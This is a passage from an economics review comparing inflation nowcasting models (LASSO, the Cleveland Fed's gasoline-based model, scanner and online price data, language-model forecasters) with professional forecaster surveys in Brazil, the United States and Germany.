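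The month-end figure is better than Boaretto and Medeiros's, whose best model was slightly less accurate than the ex-post survey on nearly the same date. The weekly data may explain the difference, because they give the model price information up to the last few days. The samples and benchmarks also differ a little, and the two results are compatible.

These gains also came late, with large ones accumulating only from September 2020. Before the pandemic, LASSO was at most slightly ahead. The sample ends in December 2022, later than in any of the other Brazilian studies discussed here, so none of them show whether the models kept their lead after the surge.

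In the nowcasts for days 8 and 15, the survey's estimated coefficient averages about 0.7 and rises above 0.8 near the end of the sample. On day 15, the IPC-S has a coefficient of 0.16 and the Fipe index 0.10, so an IPC-S reading 0.30 points higher raises the nowcast by about 0.05 points if nothing else changes. The model therefore mostly makes a modest correction to the consensus. Once the IPCA-15 is out, its coefficient often reaches 0.5 and the survey's falls considerably.

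Schnorrenberger and colleagues also ran the models without the survey, which is a cleaner test than comparing two autoregressions that also differ in their seasonal terms. Including the survey improved the shrinkage methods' accuracy by an average of 27% on day 8 and 36% at the end of the month. If those averages apply to LASSO, it would be less accurate than Focus without the survey data, with a relative RMSE of at least 1.05 on day 8 and 1.24 at the end of the month.

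Schnorrenberger and colleagues also used LASSO to predict the survey's error and added the prediction to the consensus. This variant did even better early in the month, beating the survey by 18.5% on day 8 and 16.5% on day 15, but on the later dates it was clearly less accurate than the best direct models.

How a researcher handles missing data can matter more than which method they choose. The main models leave out the IPCA-15 until it is published. Schnorrenberger and colleagues also tried keeping every monthly index in the equation, filling the gaps with old figures, and adding earlier weekly values. The accuracy of the shrinkage methods fell by up to nearly 60% on average, because the equation had been fitted with the current month's IPCA-15 but the forecasts used last month's.

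### Fifty methods at the central bank

The widest search is *Machine Learning Methods for Inflation Forecasting in Brazil* (Araujo and Gaglianone, 2022), by two economists at the Central Bank of Brazil. It compares 50 methods using 167 variables with three lags each, or 501 series. The journal version (Araujo and Gaglianone, 2023) covers the same methods and series. Their shortest-horizon forecasts (h = 1 here) were made at the end of one month for the next, about 40 days before the inflation figure was published. There were 92 of these, for January 2014 to August 2021.

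A weighted combination of forecasts was the most accurate at that horizon. The forecasts considered for the combination included the Focus median and *breakeven inflation*, the rate implied by the gap in yield between ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds. The combination's mean squared error was 47% below that of an ARMA model, which uses only past inflation and past errors, so its root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.73 times the ARMA model's.

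This is weak evidence on whether the combination beat the survey, because Araujo and Gaglianone tested every method against the ARMA model, not against Focus. In Boaretto and Medeiros's results for h = 1, the available survey alone had a mean squared error 37% below a plain autoregression's. The two studies differ in sample and method, but the comparison suggests that much of the 47% could come from the survey. The ten best forecasts at this horizon included Focus and breakeven inflation, along with other combinations that could draw on both.

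The models also had information that survey respondents lacked, because Araujo and Gaglianone did not reproduce the release calendar. To forecast June, they used survey answers from 31 May alongside other data for May, including that month's IPCA, which is not published until around 10 June. The survey still finished in the top ten of 50, which counts in its favor.

The ranking of methods also changes with the horizon. Random forests and other tree-based methods do badly in nowcasts but were among the best at forecasting inflation a year or more ahead, where no single predictor dominates. Boaretto and Medeiros found the same for horizons of eight months or more.

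In December 2025, Brazil's central bank described how it produces machine-learning forecasts of inflation with a method based on Araujo and Gaglianone's study. It reported that breakeven inflation added to the forecasts' predictive power.

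## Can a small model beat the American surveys?

Since 1999, a model built on ten data series has nowcast American headline inflation more accurately than both the Blue Chip consensus and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). Most of its advantage comes from gasoline prices, which the survey respondents could also have looked up. For core inflation, the model and the SPF were about equally accurate until the pandemic. The Bloomberg consensus, which dates from the last week before a release, is a harder benchmark, and no one seems to have systematically compared the model with it.

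### From pump prices to a nowcast

*Nowcasting U.S. Headline and Core Inflation* (Knotek and Zaman, 2015) describes the model in full. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, where Knotek and Zaman work, has published its nowcasts every business day since early 2014. The model uses ten data series. Eight are monthly price indices, and the other two are the average pump price of gasoline, from a weekly government survey of about 800 filling stations, and the daily price of Brent crude oil. Only six of the ten affect the CPI nowcast. The other four are used for the PCE index.

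In this example, which uses invented figures, it is 22 June. May's CPI came out a week ago, and June's is due in about three weeks.

For core and food inflation, the model uses the average monthly rate of the past 12 months, here 0.25% for core and 0.20% for food. Neither average includes any information from June.

The new information comes from gasoline prices. The three pump prices so far in June are $3.08, $3.12 and $3.16 a gallon, an average of $3.12, which is 4.0% more than May's average of $3.00. The monthly CPI rate is seasonally adjusted, so the model has to adjust the gasoline increase too. In the past three Junes, pump prices rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than the seasonally adjusted gasoline index. Subtracting 1.5 points leaves seasonally adjusted gasoline inflation of 2.5%.

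A regression joins the parts:

$\pi_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1\pi^{\text{core}}_t + \beta_2\pi^{\text{food}}_t + \beta_3\pi^{\text{gas}}_t + e_t$

According to a technical guide, the Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting*, the coefficients come from the latest 24 months of data. Suppose they are 0.01, 0.80, 0.13 and 0.04. The nowcast is then

$0.01 + 0.80(0.25) + 0.13(0.20) + 0.04(2.5) = 0.336$

or 0.34%. If the last pump price of the month is $3.24, the June average rises to $3.15, gasoline inflation to 3.5% and the nowcast to 0.38%.

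On 31 May there were no pump prices for June, so the model would have used oil prices instead. It relates the two prices over the past 60 months with an equation, perhaps $1.20 plus 0.025 times the price of a barrel. At May's average oil price of $70, that equation gives $2.95, which is 5 cents below the actual gasoline price. At the end-of-May oil price of $75, it gives $3.075. A second regression estimates how much of such a gap usually remains a month later. If it is 60%, the forecast for June is $3.075 plus 3 cents, or about 3.5% above May. After the seasonal correction, and with the same figures for core and food, the nowcast is 0.32%.

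The model's equation depends on which data are available. If the model has a gasoline figure for a month, it uses the joining regression; otherwise it uses the average headline rate of the past 12 months. When the CPI has been published but the PCE index has not, a simple regression estimates the PCE index from the CPI. The oil price extends the gasoline forecast by only one month, so the model has some current data for h = 1 and almost none for h = 2.

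The table shows the model's RMSE for monthly CPI inflation from September 2000 to June 2015, in percentage points.

| Nowcast made on | Days before publication (approximate) | Headline | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day of the previous month | 45 | 0.294 | 0.089 |
| Day 8 | 37 | 0.194 | 0.089 |
| Day 15 | 30 | 0.159 | 0.087 |
| Day 22 | 23 | 0.139 | 0.087 |
| Last day of the month | 15 | 0.133 | 0.087 |

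The small model's error for headline inflation falls by more than half during the month, while its error for core inflation hardly changes. A factor model with 24 series had a headline error of 0.273 at the end of the month, twice that of the small model, so a bigger dataset does not guarantee a better nowcast.

### The record against Blue Chip and the SPF

Both surveys collect forecasts of quarterly inflation, so Knotek and Zaman built quarterly nowcasts by combining the monthly figures already published with the model's forecasts for the missing months. They compared each survey with the nowcast for the date on which respondents answered. Up to mid-2013, the nowcasts are reconstructed from the data available at the time. After that, they are the ones the bank published, as Knotek and Zaman (2023) explain in *A Real-Time Assessment of Inflation Nowcasting at the Cleveland Fed*, so the last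 38 of the 95 quarters are free of hindsight.

The next table uses the second quarter as an example, but the errors cover all quarters from the second quarter of 1999 to the fourth quarter of 2022. The errors are in annualised percentage points.

| Blue Chip survey | Monthly CPIs still missing | Weeks before the last of them | Model RMSE | Blue Chip RMSE | Relative RMSE, 1999–2022 | Relative RMSE, 2020–2022 |
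|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | March to June | About 14 | 1.861 | 1.964 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Early May | April to June | About 10 | 1.281 | 1.523 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Early June | May and June | About 6 | 0.539 | 0.854 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Early July | June | 1 to 2 | 0.262 | 0.425 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Knotek and Zaman used the Giacomini-White test, which is related to the Diebold-Mariano test and gave very similar results in their earlier study. Over the long sample, the model's lead is significant at the 1% level in the third and fourth surveys but only at the 10% level in the second, and in the first it could easily be due to chance. The model does best when little of the quarter remains to be forecast. In early April, when the result depends partly on May and June, its lead is very small.

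The SPF comparison has only one date per quarter, around the middle, but covers four measures of inflation. The headline CPI figures start in 1999 and the others in 2007.

| Measure | Model RMSE | SPF RMSE | Relative RMSE, to 2022 | Relative RMSE, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline CPI | 1.118 | 1.510 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Headline PCE | 0.874 | 1.128 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Core CPI | 0.708 | 1.062 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
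| Core PCE | 0.563 | 0.780 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The model's lead on headline inflation is statistically significant, at the 1% level for the CPI and the 5% level for the PCE index. The published figures imply that the model was also ahead before the pandemic, with an error on the headline CPI from 1999 to 2019 of about 0.93 points against the SPF's 1.27. At the end of 2022, when inflation began to ease, respondents to both surveys did better than the model.

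### A doubtful lead on core inflation

The core ratios look even better than the headline ones, but neither is significant. Nearly all of the gain comes from the twelve quarters from 2020 to 2022. By the same calculation, the core CPI errors before then were 0.52 points for the model and 0.55 for the SPF. The errors were also close in the 2015 study, whose sample ended in the middle of that year, at 0.565 for the model and 0.577 for the SPF.

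Even the pandemic gain may be due partly to a coincidence of dates. If the model's published RMSE of 1.229 on the core CPI over twelve quarters is right, no single error can have been larger than about 4.3 points. But core prices rose at an annual rate of about 8% in the second quarter of 2021, and a 12-month average of data up to March of that year would have produced a nowcast of about 2%, which is six points too low.

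The most likely explanation is that the model's nowcast for that quarter already included April's CPI, which came out on 12 May and showed core prices up 0.9% in a month. SPF respondents normally answer before that release, and the size of their errors suggests they did this time too. The headline figures fit this explanation. From 2020 to 2022, the model's RMSE was 2.511 points on the date of the second Blue Chip survey and 1.988 on the SPF date a few days later, while the two surveys' errors were almost the same, at 2.630 and 2.636.

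If so, the comparison with Blue Chip in early May is the fairer guide to the model's mid-quarter performance during the pandemic, and it shows a lead of only 5%. The SPF results for those years need checking against the exact dates. The lead on headline inflation before 2020 does not depend on them.

### What gasoline contributes

If gasoline makes up 4% of the basket and its price changes by 5% in a month, the CPI moves by 0.2%, more than twice the model's typical error on core inflation.

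In their 2015 study, Knotek and Zaman removed parts of the model one at a time. Without gasoline, the RMSE for quarterly CPI inflation rose by 67% in the first half of the quarter and by 95% in the second. Without oil it rose by 11% and 2%, and without food by 1% and 2%. Up to 2015, the model's error was 0.71 times the SPF's, and a 67% increase would have raised that ratio to about 1.19. Without gasoline, the model would therefore have been less accurate than the SPF, and also less accurate than the third Blue Chip survey of the quarter.

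For example, the model's nowcast of annualised headline inflation in the second quarter of 2022 rose from 7.9% on 1 April to 10.0% on 12 July, and the outcome was 10.5%. Over the same period, its nowcast of core inflation fell from 6.4% to 6.3%, and the outcome was 6.6%.

The fourth quarter of 2008 was a more extreme case. In the middle of that quarter, the model's nowcast was already −7%, about two points above the outcome, while the SPF median was about six points too high. That quarter accounts for roughly half of the model's total gain over the SPF up to 2015. Leaving it out would reduce the model's lead in RMSE from 29% to about 20%.

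The short estimation window also helps. When Knotek and Zaman fitted the joining regression to ten years of data instead of two, CPI errors rose by 25% in the first half of the quarter and 38% in the second. One reason may be that gasoline takes a larger share of spending when it is expensive, so gasoline's coefficient has to change. Survey respondents can allow for this by judgement, and the short window lets the model's coefficient adjust quickly.

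### Were the surveys stale?

The model has no private information, so that cannot explain why it beat the surveys. Knotek told MNI in *Cleveland Fed Sees Higher Aug CPI Than Market* that the model's energy data are similar to those other forecasters use. Survey respondents apparently had the right data but did not fully use them.

The last Blue Chip survey for each quarter shows this most clearly. For the second quarter, that survey comes in early July, when only June's CPI is missing. An error of 0.10 percentage points in June's monthly inflation becomes an error of 0.13 points in the annualised quarterly rate. Up to 2015, Blue Chip's error at this stage was 0.399 points, equivalent to about 0.30 points on a single month. That is no better than the model's monthly nowcast made the day before the month begins, when none of that month's pump prices are available.

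Later revisions to seasonal factors exaggerate the figure, because they change the other months of the quarter too. But they affect both the survey's error and the model's, and the model's error at the same stage was equivalent to only 0.20. Perhaps respondents who fill in a long table of economic variables don't recalculate inflation for a quarter that is already over, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

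Knotek and Zaman compared the model with the Greenbook forecasts of the Federal Reserve staff, who follow the current quarter closely. The comparison runs from 1999 to 2009 for the CPI and from 2000 to 2009 for the PCE index. It treats the first half of a quarter as running to the 20th of the middle month.

| Measure | Model RMSE, first half | Staff RMSE, first half | Model RMSE, second half | Staff RMSE, second half |
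|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline CPI | 1.321 | 1.090 | 0.364 | 0.322 |
| Core CPI | 0.503 | 0.528 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Headline PCE | 1.004 | 0.859 | 0.398 | 0.349 |
| Core PCE | 0.590 | 0.554 | 0.422 | 0.400 |

Knotek and Zaman describe the model's and the staff's forecasts as basically comparable, and none of the differences is statistically significant. However, the staff were more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, and their error on headline CPI early in the quarter was 17% smaller. With about 40 quarters of data, a real advantage of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Attentive professionals seem to have been at least as accurate as the model in years when it was beating the two surveys.

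Matching dates ensures that respondents could have seen the same data as the model, but it cannot correct for inattention. Some respondents may have answered days before the deadline or copied last month's figure. The SPF also has no daily record like the Focus survey's, so nobody knows what its members would have forecast for June's CPI in the week before its release. The model's lead over the SPF is therefore known for only one date, about two months before the release of the quarter's last monthly figure.

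### The week before the release

The Bloomberg consensus largely avoids these problems. It is the median of the forecasts economists give for a particular monthly figure in the last week before publication. By then, economists have known all of that month's pump prices for at least a week.

The model gains almost nothing from those last days because its gasoline figure is complete soon after the month ends and its core figure has not changed since the previous CPI release. Economists can meanwhile study air fares, used-car prices or a change in how statisticians measure rents. If they have an advantage, it should be in core inflation, where the model uses only a 12-month average.

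No published study seems to have run the proper test, which would compare the RMSEs of a small model and the surveys over many releases. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a live trial of language models as nowcasters. It used the Cleveland nowcast and the Bloomberg consensus as benchmarks and simulated hourly bets in a prediction market, each on the range of outcomes that contained the latest forecast.

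Returns from such bets measure accuracy imperfectly because they also depend on what the bets cost. A winning contract that pays $1 returns 100% if it cost 50 cents and 25% if it cost 80 cents, so a correct forecast earns more when traders think the outcome is less likely. The trial also lasted only six months, which provides too few monthly CPI releases to rank two forecasts.

August 2022 is a well-known case in the model's favor. Days before the release, the nowcast was 0.1% for headline inflation and 0.5% for core, while market forecasts were −0.1% and 0.3%. The outcomes were 0.1% and 0.6%. Most of the gap between the headline forecasts came from the 0.2-point gap on core, which makes up about four-fifths of the CPI, and little came from gasoline. The model did better because core inflation had been high for a year and stayed high.

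The same reliance on a 12-month average soon made the Cleveland nowcast less accurate, because the average responds slowly when inflation changes. MNI's *Will Consensus Underestimate Core CPI Again?*, published before the October 2022 release, noted that the consensus had been too low on core inflation in five of the previous six months. The Cleveland nowcast had also missed in each of those months. When inflation then eased, the nowcast was about 0.3 percentage points too high for both October and November, or 0.2 after revisions, according to MNI's *Cleveland Fed Nowcast Puts Core CPI At 0.46% After Recent Overshoots*. If monthly core inflation drops from 0.5% to 0.3% and stays there, a 12-month average is still at 0.4% half a year later.

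### The month without prices

The government shutdown of autumn 2025 stopped price collection until 14 November, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics never published an October CPI. For a while the model's output stood in for the official figure. Fox Business' *Shutdown delays October inflation report* reported the Cleveland nowcast for the year to October, 2.96% for headline inflation and 2.99% for core.

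The November CPI, published on 18 December, was far below every forecast, with prices up 2.7% over the year and core prices up 2.6%. The blog post *Inflation* (2025) compared these figures with the Cleveland nowcasts of 2.99% and 2.95% and the Bloomberg survey's 3.1% for both. Other surveys were slightly closer. CBS News' *CPI report shows inflation rose at a 2.7% annual pace in November* cited a FactSet consensus of 3.0% for headline inflation, and CME Group listed a consensus of 3.0% for core.

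Much of the miss came from old rents that the bureau had carried forward. Housing was the most distorted category, according to Fortune (2025). It makes up over 40% of the core index, so the freeze lowered core inflation more than headline inflation. An economist quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US consumer inflation cools unexpectedly in November* (2025) suspected that an unusually large share of the November prices came from the Black Friday sales.

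The consensus missed by at least as much as the model did that month, even though economists knew that the shutdown had interrupted data collection and the model's equations didn't allow for it. The differences between the forecasts are small and partly due to rounding, so they are weak evidence of which is better. But the result does show that knowing about an unusual event is of limited use to a forecaster who can't tell how large its effect will be.

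The gap also left the model without two monthly inputs. The bureau published a price level for November but not for October, so neither month had a monthly rate. The Cleveland Fed explains in *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) that it used the model's own estimate for October and calculated November's rate from the rest of the two-month change. Core prices rose by 0.2% over the two months, so if the model's estimate for October was 0.3%, November's rate had to be about −0.1%.

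This split made no difference to the core nowcast while both months were in the 12-month average, because their sum was fixed, but it began to matter once October 2025 dropped out. On 27 November 2026, the Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting* page gave core inflation nowcasts of 0.21% for that month and 2.87% for the year. Together these imply that the model still uses roughly −0.1% for core inflation in November 2025. Splitting the two months' combined inflation evenly would raise the latest core nowcast by about 0.02 points.

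The headline nowcast for November 2026 was zero. With core inflation at 0.21% and food prices probably rising too, cheaper gasoline must have subtracted about 0.2 points from the headline rate.

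## Do online prices and scanner data make up for what respondents know?

If survey respondents forecast well because they see prices early, a model given the same prices should do as well. Retail gasoline prices let a ten-series American model beat two surveys on headline inflation, and researchers have since given models millions of shop prices. The closest thing to a proper test comes from Germany, where models using shop prices matched or beat the Bloomberg consensus for the month in progress. But the researchers also gave those models fuel prices, holiday prices and manual estimates of the effects of announced policy changes. In the United States, data beyond gasoline prices have added little.

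### From the checkout to an index

*Scanner data* record purchases by barcode, with the price paid and the quantity. *Scraped* prices are those that a program copies from retailers' websites.

*Nowcasting consumer price inflation using high-frequency scanner data* (Beck, Carstensen and colleagues, 2023) uses purchases that about 30,000 German households record for the market research company GfK. The panel covers some 200,000 products, mostly food, drink and toiletries, and GfK delivers each week's data on the following Monday. The researchers used these data to build more than 180 weekly price indices, each for a narrow item such as butter or coffee beans.

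Averaging the price of every pack sold would give the wrong answer. Suppose one butter costs €2.00 and another €3.00, and households buy one of each, so the average is €2.50. The next week both cost 5% more, but households buy three of the cheap one and one of the dear one. The average falls to €2.36, although every price has risen. A regression avoids this by giving each product its own price level:

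$\ln p_{it} = \beta_0 + \delta_t + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$

Here $p_{it}$ is the price of product $i$ in week $t$, $\gamma_i$ is the part specific to the product, and $\delta_t$ is the price movement all products share that week. The regression gives more weight to products on which households spend more. The index is $100\exp(\delta_t)$, which in the example rises from 100 to 105. Beck's team re-estimate the regression on a moving window of 49 weeks and link each new result to the existing index without changing its past values, so their historical tests use the figures a forecaster would have had at the time.

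Scraped prices can be available even sooner. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) reports that the company PriceStats publishes daily indices for 23 countries with a three-day lag. But websites don't show how much of each product people buy, so the index weights have to come from another source.

Product turnover can also distort online price indices. A shirt might go on sale at €30, drop to €15 in the clearance and then disappear, while its successor starts at €30. An index that follows only identical products records the fall but misses the return to €30. Bertolotto (2018), in *Online Price Index with Product Replacement*, reports that the usual methods make online indices drift downwards abnormally, and proposes linking each discontinued product to its closest match, much as a specialist at a statistical office would. Strasser, Wieland and Macias (2023), in *E-commerce and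 Price Setting*, also found that careful sampling of online prices is crucial for nowcasting inflation in ordinary shops.

The index covers only part of what households pay for, however good it is. The table shows the shares of the German basket that Beck's team could match with scanner data.

| Part of the basket | Weight (%) | Weight matched by scanner data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed food | 2.4 | 2.0 |
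| Processed food, drink and tobacco | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Other goods except energy | 23.0 | 1.8 |
| Energy and services, including rents | 63.5 | 0 |

The matched prices make up about 12% of the basket, so if they rise by one percentage point more than a forecaster expected, headline inflation is only 0.12 points higher. Services make up about half of the basket, and the only early service prices the researchers had were for package holidays, from a travel booking system. They don't expect the missing service prices to matter much, because most either change rarely or are set administratively. That is reasonable except in months when a regulated price changes.

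### Supermarket prices against the Bloomberg consensus

Beck and colleagues nowcast Germany's annual inflation rate for each month from January 2016 to December 2022, using data up to days 7, 14, 21 and 28 of the month. Germany publishes a first estimate around the end of the same month. In September 2022, the four dates were 22, 15, 8 and 1 days before publication.

Their *bottom-up* method has an equation for every item in the basket. The equation for butter relates the month's official price change to earlier official changes, the calendar and the four weekly changes in the scanner index. On day 14 the last two weeks are missing, so the method uses the second week's figure for both. Equations for items without weekly data include only the item's own past price changes and seasonal terms. The method then combines the item forecasts into a headline inflation forecast using the official weights.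 A second, *direct* method mostly uses LASSO to forecast whole components, such as processed food, from all the relevant weekly series.

The first comparison was with a model that used the same item-by-item approach without any weekly data. On day 7, the scanner data cut the error for sweet peppers almost in half. They helped most with fruit, vegetables and dairy products, and little with non-food goods, for which the scanner indices follow the official ones less closely. For headline inflation, the bottom-up method's error was 18% smaller than the other model's on day 7 and up to about 32% smaller later in the month. The later improvement came mainly from energy and package holidays. Energy was also the component that improved most on day 7, when its error was 47% smaller. The headline comparison adds all the new data at once, so it doesn't show how much the supermarket prices contributed.

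The second rival was a survey. In the autumn of 2022, Bloomberg's respondents answered between about the 20th and the 27th of the month. Beck's team compared the two sides by keeping a running total of the differences in squared error:

- With data up to day 7, Bloomberg was far more accurate after the pandemic. The model was also missing something public at that point, because it used its own estimates of the previous month's item prices although a first official figure for headline inflation was already out.
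- With data up to day 14, the bottom-up method was roughly level with Bloomberg until the pandemic and clearly ahead by the end of 2022.
- The direct method was ahead before the pandemic if it had data up to at least day 21, but lost ground when inflation rose in 2021. Over the whole period it clearly won only with data up to day 28.

The day-14 result is the most impressive, because respondents answered about a week later and could have seen more information. The day-28 result is doubtful, because the data could arrive after the first official estimate. For example, data up to Friday 28 October 2022 would have reached a forecaster on Monday the 31st, but the estimate came out on the 28th. Day 21 is the latest date on which someone could reliably have run these models before publication.

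The models that outperformed the surveys also included some judgement. The researchers added estimates of announced policy changes by hand in five months: the temporary cut in value-added tax in July 2020 and its reversal in January 2021, the start and end of cheap public transport tickets in 2022, and emergency aid for gas and heating in December 2022. They did this because professional forecasters knew of these measures in advance, and they say that larger errors in services and durable goods would otherwise have worsened the headline results.

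This mattered a lot in January 2021, when the standard tax rate went back from 16% to 19%. A shop that passed on the whole increase would have raised its prices by 2.6%. The researchers' simple assumption about the effect proved more accurate than the economists' forecasts and considerably widened the bottom-up method's lead. But they chose that assumption after the event, and although they tried to use only what people knew beforehand, a forecaster working in January 2021 might have chosen a different one.

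Both methods also strongly outperformed the survey by Consensus Economics, another forecast collector, over the 20 months available. Its respondents answer in the second week of the month, so nowcasts made later used newer data.

Early prices therefore seem to close much of the gap in Germany, even without the survey as a predictor. In Brazil, models that used weekly price indices but not the Focus survey were still less accurate than the survey. One likely reason for the difference is that the Brazilian models had no information about coming tariff and tax changes.

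### Do online prices work elsewhere?

*Forecasting inflation with online prices* (Aparicio and Bertolotto, 2020) makes the boldest claim. It used online price indices to forecast the consumer price index in Australia, Canada, the United States and seven European countries, and its forecasts beat statistical benchmarks in all ten. Its one-month forecasts were also more accurate than those of Bloomberg's respondents, who predict only the current month's inflation, and its quarterly forecasts for the United States were substantially more accurate than the SPF's.

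If the one-month forecast really dates from a month before the survey's, the result is surprising, because the Focus survey's own error nearly halves over the last month before publication and a model would have to make up for that whole improvement. Online prices may explain how it could. Strasser and colleagues report that they change more often than prices in ordinary shops, so a rise in costs may reach them sooner. Aparicio and Bertolotto found that online indices anticipate turns in official inflation by more than a month, but Bertolotto was affiliated with PriceStats, and a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

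The win over the SPF is weaker evidence for the value of online prices, since the ten-series model also beats the SPF, mainly because of gasoline. Knotek and Zaman point out that, for the United States, Aparicio and Bertolotto's forecasts using online prices were not significantly better than those from models using ordinary fuel prices. So there is little evidence that online prices improve US forecasts beyond what a weekly survey of gas stations would allow.

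Most other work covers only food. *Nowcasting food inflation with a massive amount of online prices* (Macias, Stelmasiak and Szafranek, 2023) used Polish prices gathered from major retailers' websites since 2009 and found that the online price changes were effective nowcasts even before any modelling. SUERF's *What micro price data teach us about the inflation process* describes the reduction in error as substantial and statistically significant, and adds that classifying and selecting products and applying the official method exactly took a lot of work. The advantage grew in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted ordinary price patterns. Because lockdowns also kept price collectors out of food shops in many European countries, Jaworski (2021) built an automated Polish index in *Measuring food inflation during the COVID-19 pandemic in real time*.

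The Polish nowcasting study compared its forecasts with those of simple models that use only a series' own past. The same is broadly true of an earlier Polish paper, Macias and Stelmasiak's *Food inflation nowcasting with web scraped data*, and of Beer, Ferstl and Graf's *Improving disaggregated short-term food inflation forecasts with webscraped data* (2026), which uses daily Austrian supermarket prices. These studies are good evidence that models forecast food inflation better with early food prices than without them. They can't show whether such models match professional forecasters, who usually report a forecast for total inflation but not for food.

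Survey respondents may already have such data. Zhao and colleagues note that Bloomberg's contributors may draw on paid subscriptions, commercial data vendors and internal sources, though the survey doesn't record which sources were used for any estimate. If the best-informed respondents already buy scraped prices, a model given the same prices should forecast no more accurately than they do, unless it uses the data better.

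### A hundred and fifty series, or ten

American researchers have also tried to improve nowcasts by adding more series of every kind. Knotek and Zaman review three attempts, all judged against their own ten-series model or an extension of it:

| Attempt | What it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modugno (2013) | Factor model with 8 monthly, 4 weekly and 15 daily series | Not more accurate |
| Clark and colleagues (2022) | Random forest with 150 variables | About equally accurate |
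| Garciga, Knotek and Zaman (2024) | The ten series plus price questions from regional Federal Reserve surveys | More accurate, but only in the recent period |

Knotek and Zaman conclude that neither more data nor more sophisticated methods have clearly improved nowcasts in all cases. They have an interest in that conclusion because the small model is theirs, but Clark and colleagues' result also supports it.

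The German and American findings conflict less than they appear to. In both countries, adding fuel prices greatly improves a nowcast. Any further data must predict the remaining error, which comes largely from services, rents and one-off changes that neither supermarket scanner data nor an index of industrial production records. German food prices measure part of the consumer price index directly, whereas many of a model's 150 variables may contain no information about next week's release.

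### Language models as forecasters

A language model with web search could in principle look up pump prices, read about a tax change and adjust its forecast, as a survey respondent does. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) cites one study in which language models' inflation forecasts rivalled the SPF and another in which artificial forecasters often outperformed human experts. But this ability is hard to test on past months, because the model's training data may include the outcome, and telling the model to imagine an earlier date does not remove that information.

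*Fake Date Tests* (2026) gives a clear example of hindsight in a language model's forecast. A Qwen3 model received the data available on 15 August 2008, when American inflation was 5.5%, and had to forecast the annual rate for July 2009. Its reasoning included "the sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009". The paper's fake date test changes the date in the prompt to detect this kind of hindsight, or a more general influence of the stated date on the forecast. Passing such a test is weaker protection against hindsight than forecasting a number that nobody has published yet.

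The live trial by Zhao and colleagues meets that standard and includes a survey. Four language models that could search the web produced a nowcast of annual CPI inflation every hour, from the last week of the month until the release about ten days into the next month. The published figure could not have been in their training data or on the web while they were forecasting it. When the researchers let GPT-5 continue after a release, its nowcasts moved to the published value, so the same set-up would not have been a valid test for past months.

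The Bloomberg consensus was hard to beat, coming within 0.1 percentage points of the outcome in four of the five months from November 2025 to March 2026. The exception was probably November, when the government shutdown had distorted the index. March was harder for the language models, when gasoline rose 21.2% from the previous month and annual inflation was 3.3%.

| Model | Median nowcast for March, 2–7 April (%) | Last nowcast before release (%) | Return on simulated bets, February and March (%) |
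|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50 | 3.30 | −40.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65 | 3.42 | −72.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10 | 3.20 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65 | 2.70 | +11.2 |

March's pump prices were public by the start of April, but forecasts from three of the four models were far too low for most of the following week. GPT-5 raised its forecast on 8 April, after a report on gasoline stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting. Qwen3-80B never raised its forecast, which stayed close to core inflation of 2.6%. Access to early prices was evidently not enough to make the forecasts accurate. A regression with a gasoline term would have applied the increase in pump prices automatically.

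The returns in the last column average over every hour, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of the final forecasts. GPT-5 lost money even though its final forecast was exactly right, while Qwen3-80B ended 0.6 points too low but made money because it had done well in February. The Cleveland Fed's nowcast, which runs on the ten-series model, earned 91.5%, and the Bloomberg consensus earned 44.2%. The Cleveland figure was in the winning range for all 375 hourly bets. It is free to read online, and a model that copied it would have beaten all four. The researchers looked for signs of copying and found none.

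By another measure, GPT-5 was the only one of the four models to improve on the consensus for CPI, and the improvement was slight. The measure converts each forecast's difference from the consensus into a predicted stock market reaction and compares that with the actual reaction. It tests accuracy indirectly, and the result is based on five releases. All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

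In July and August 2026 the researchers tested a team built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which one agent gathered figures, a second checked them independently and a third reconciled the two. Across all sixteen economic indicators, the team scored slightly above the consensus, while a single agent scored below it. The team's forecasts differed from the consensus by about a quarter as much as the single agent's did, and more often in the right direction. The team's lead over the single agent on the stock market measure was not significant, and the month of testing could have included at most one CPI release.

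## Where do surveys fall short, and can their forecasts be improved?

Even a survey that is hard to beat can make predictable errors. Economists have found that consensus forecasts often adjust only partly to news and that forecasts may stay too close to the latest published figures. Correcting the slow adjustment has reduced the SPF's error for the current quarter by about 25%, but correcting for closeness to past figures has barely improved forecasts made in the last days before a CPI release. Forecasters can also try to improve on a survey by using market prices or by combining it with a model that makes different errors.

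### A consensus that moves only part of the way

*Information rigidity* means that an average forecast responds less to news than it should. One cause is that some respondents have not updated, like the Focus respondents who wait for the next ranking date. It can also occur when everyone updates, because each respondent knows that their own reading of the news may be wrong and sensibly discounts it. Suppose the consensus is 2%, and new data then suggest to forty respondents figures that average 4%. If each moves 60% of the way towards their own figure, the new consensus is 3.2%. The consensus should have moved further, because averaging forty readings removes much of the error that made each respondent cautious.

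Lago Alves, Areosa and Carvalho (2026), in *Beating the “pros” with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts*, measured this rigidity in the SPF and tried to undo it. For any quarter that respondents forecast, they treat the consensus as a weighted average:

$F_q = (1-\alpha_h)R_q + \alpha_h F_{q-1}$

Here $F_q$ is the latest consensus, $F_{q-1}$ is the consensus for the same quarter three months earlier, and $R_q$ is the forecast that would take full account of the news. The rigidity $\alpha_h$ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ by horizon. Rearranging gives the correction:

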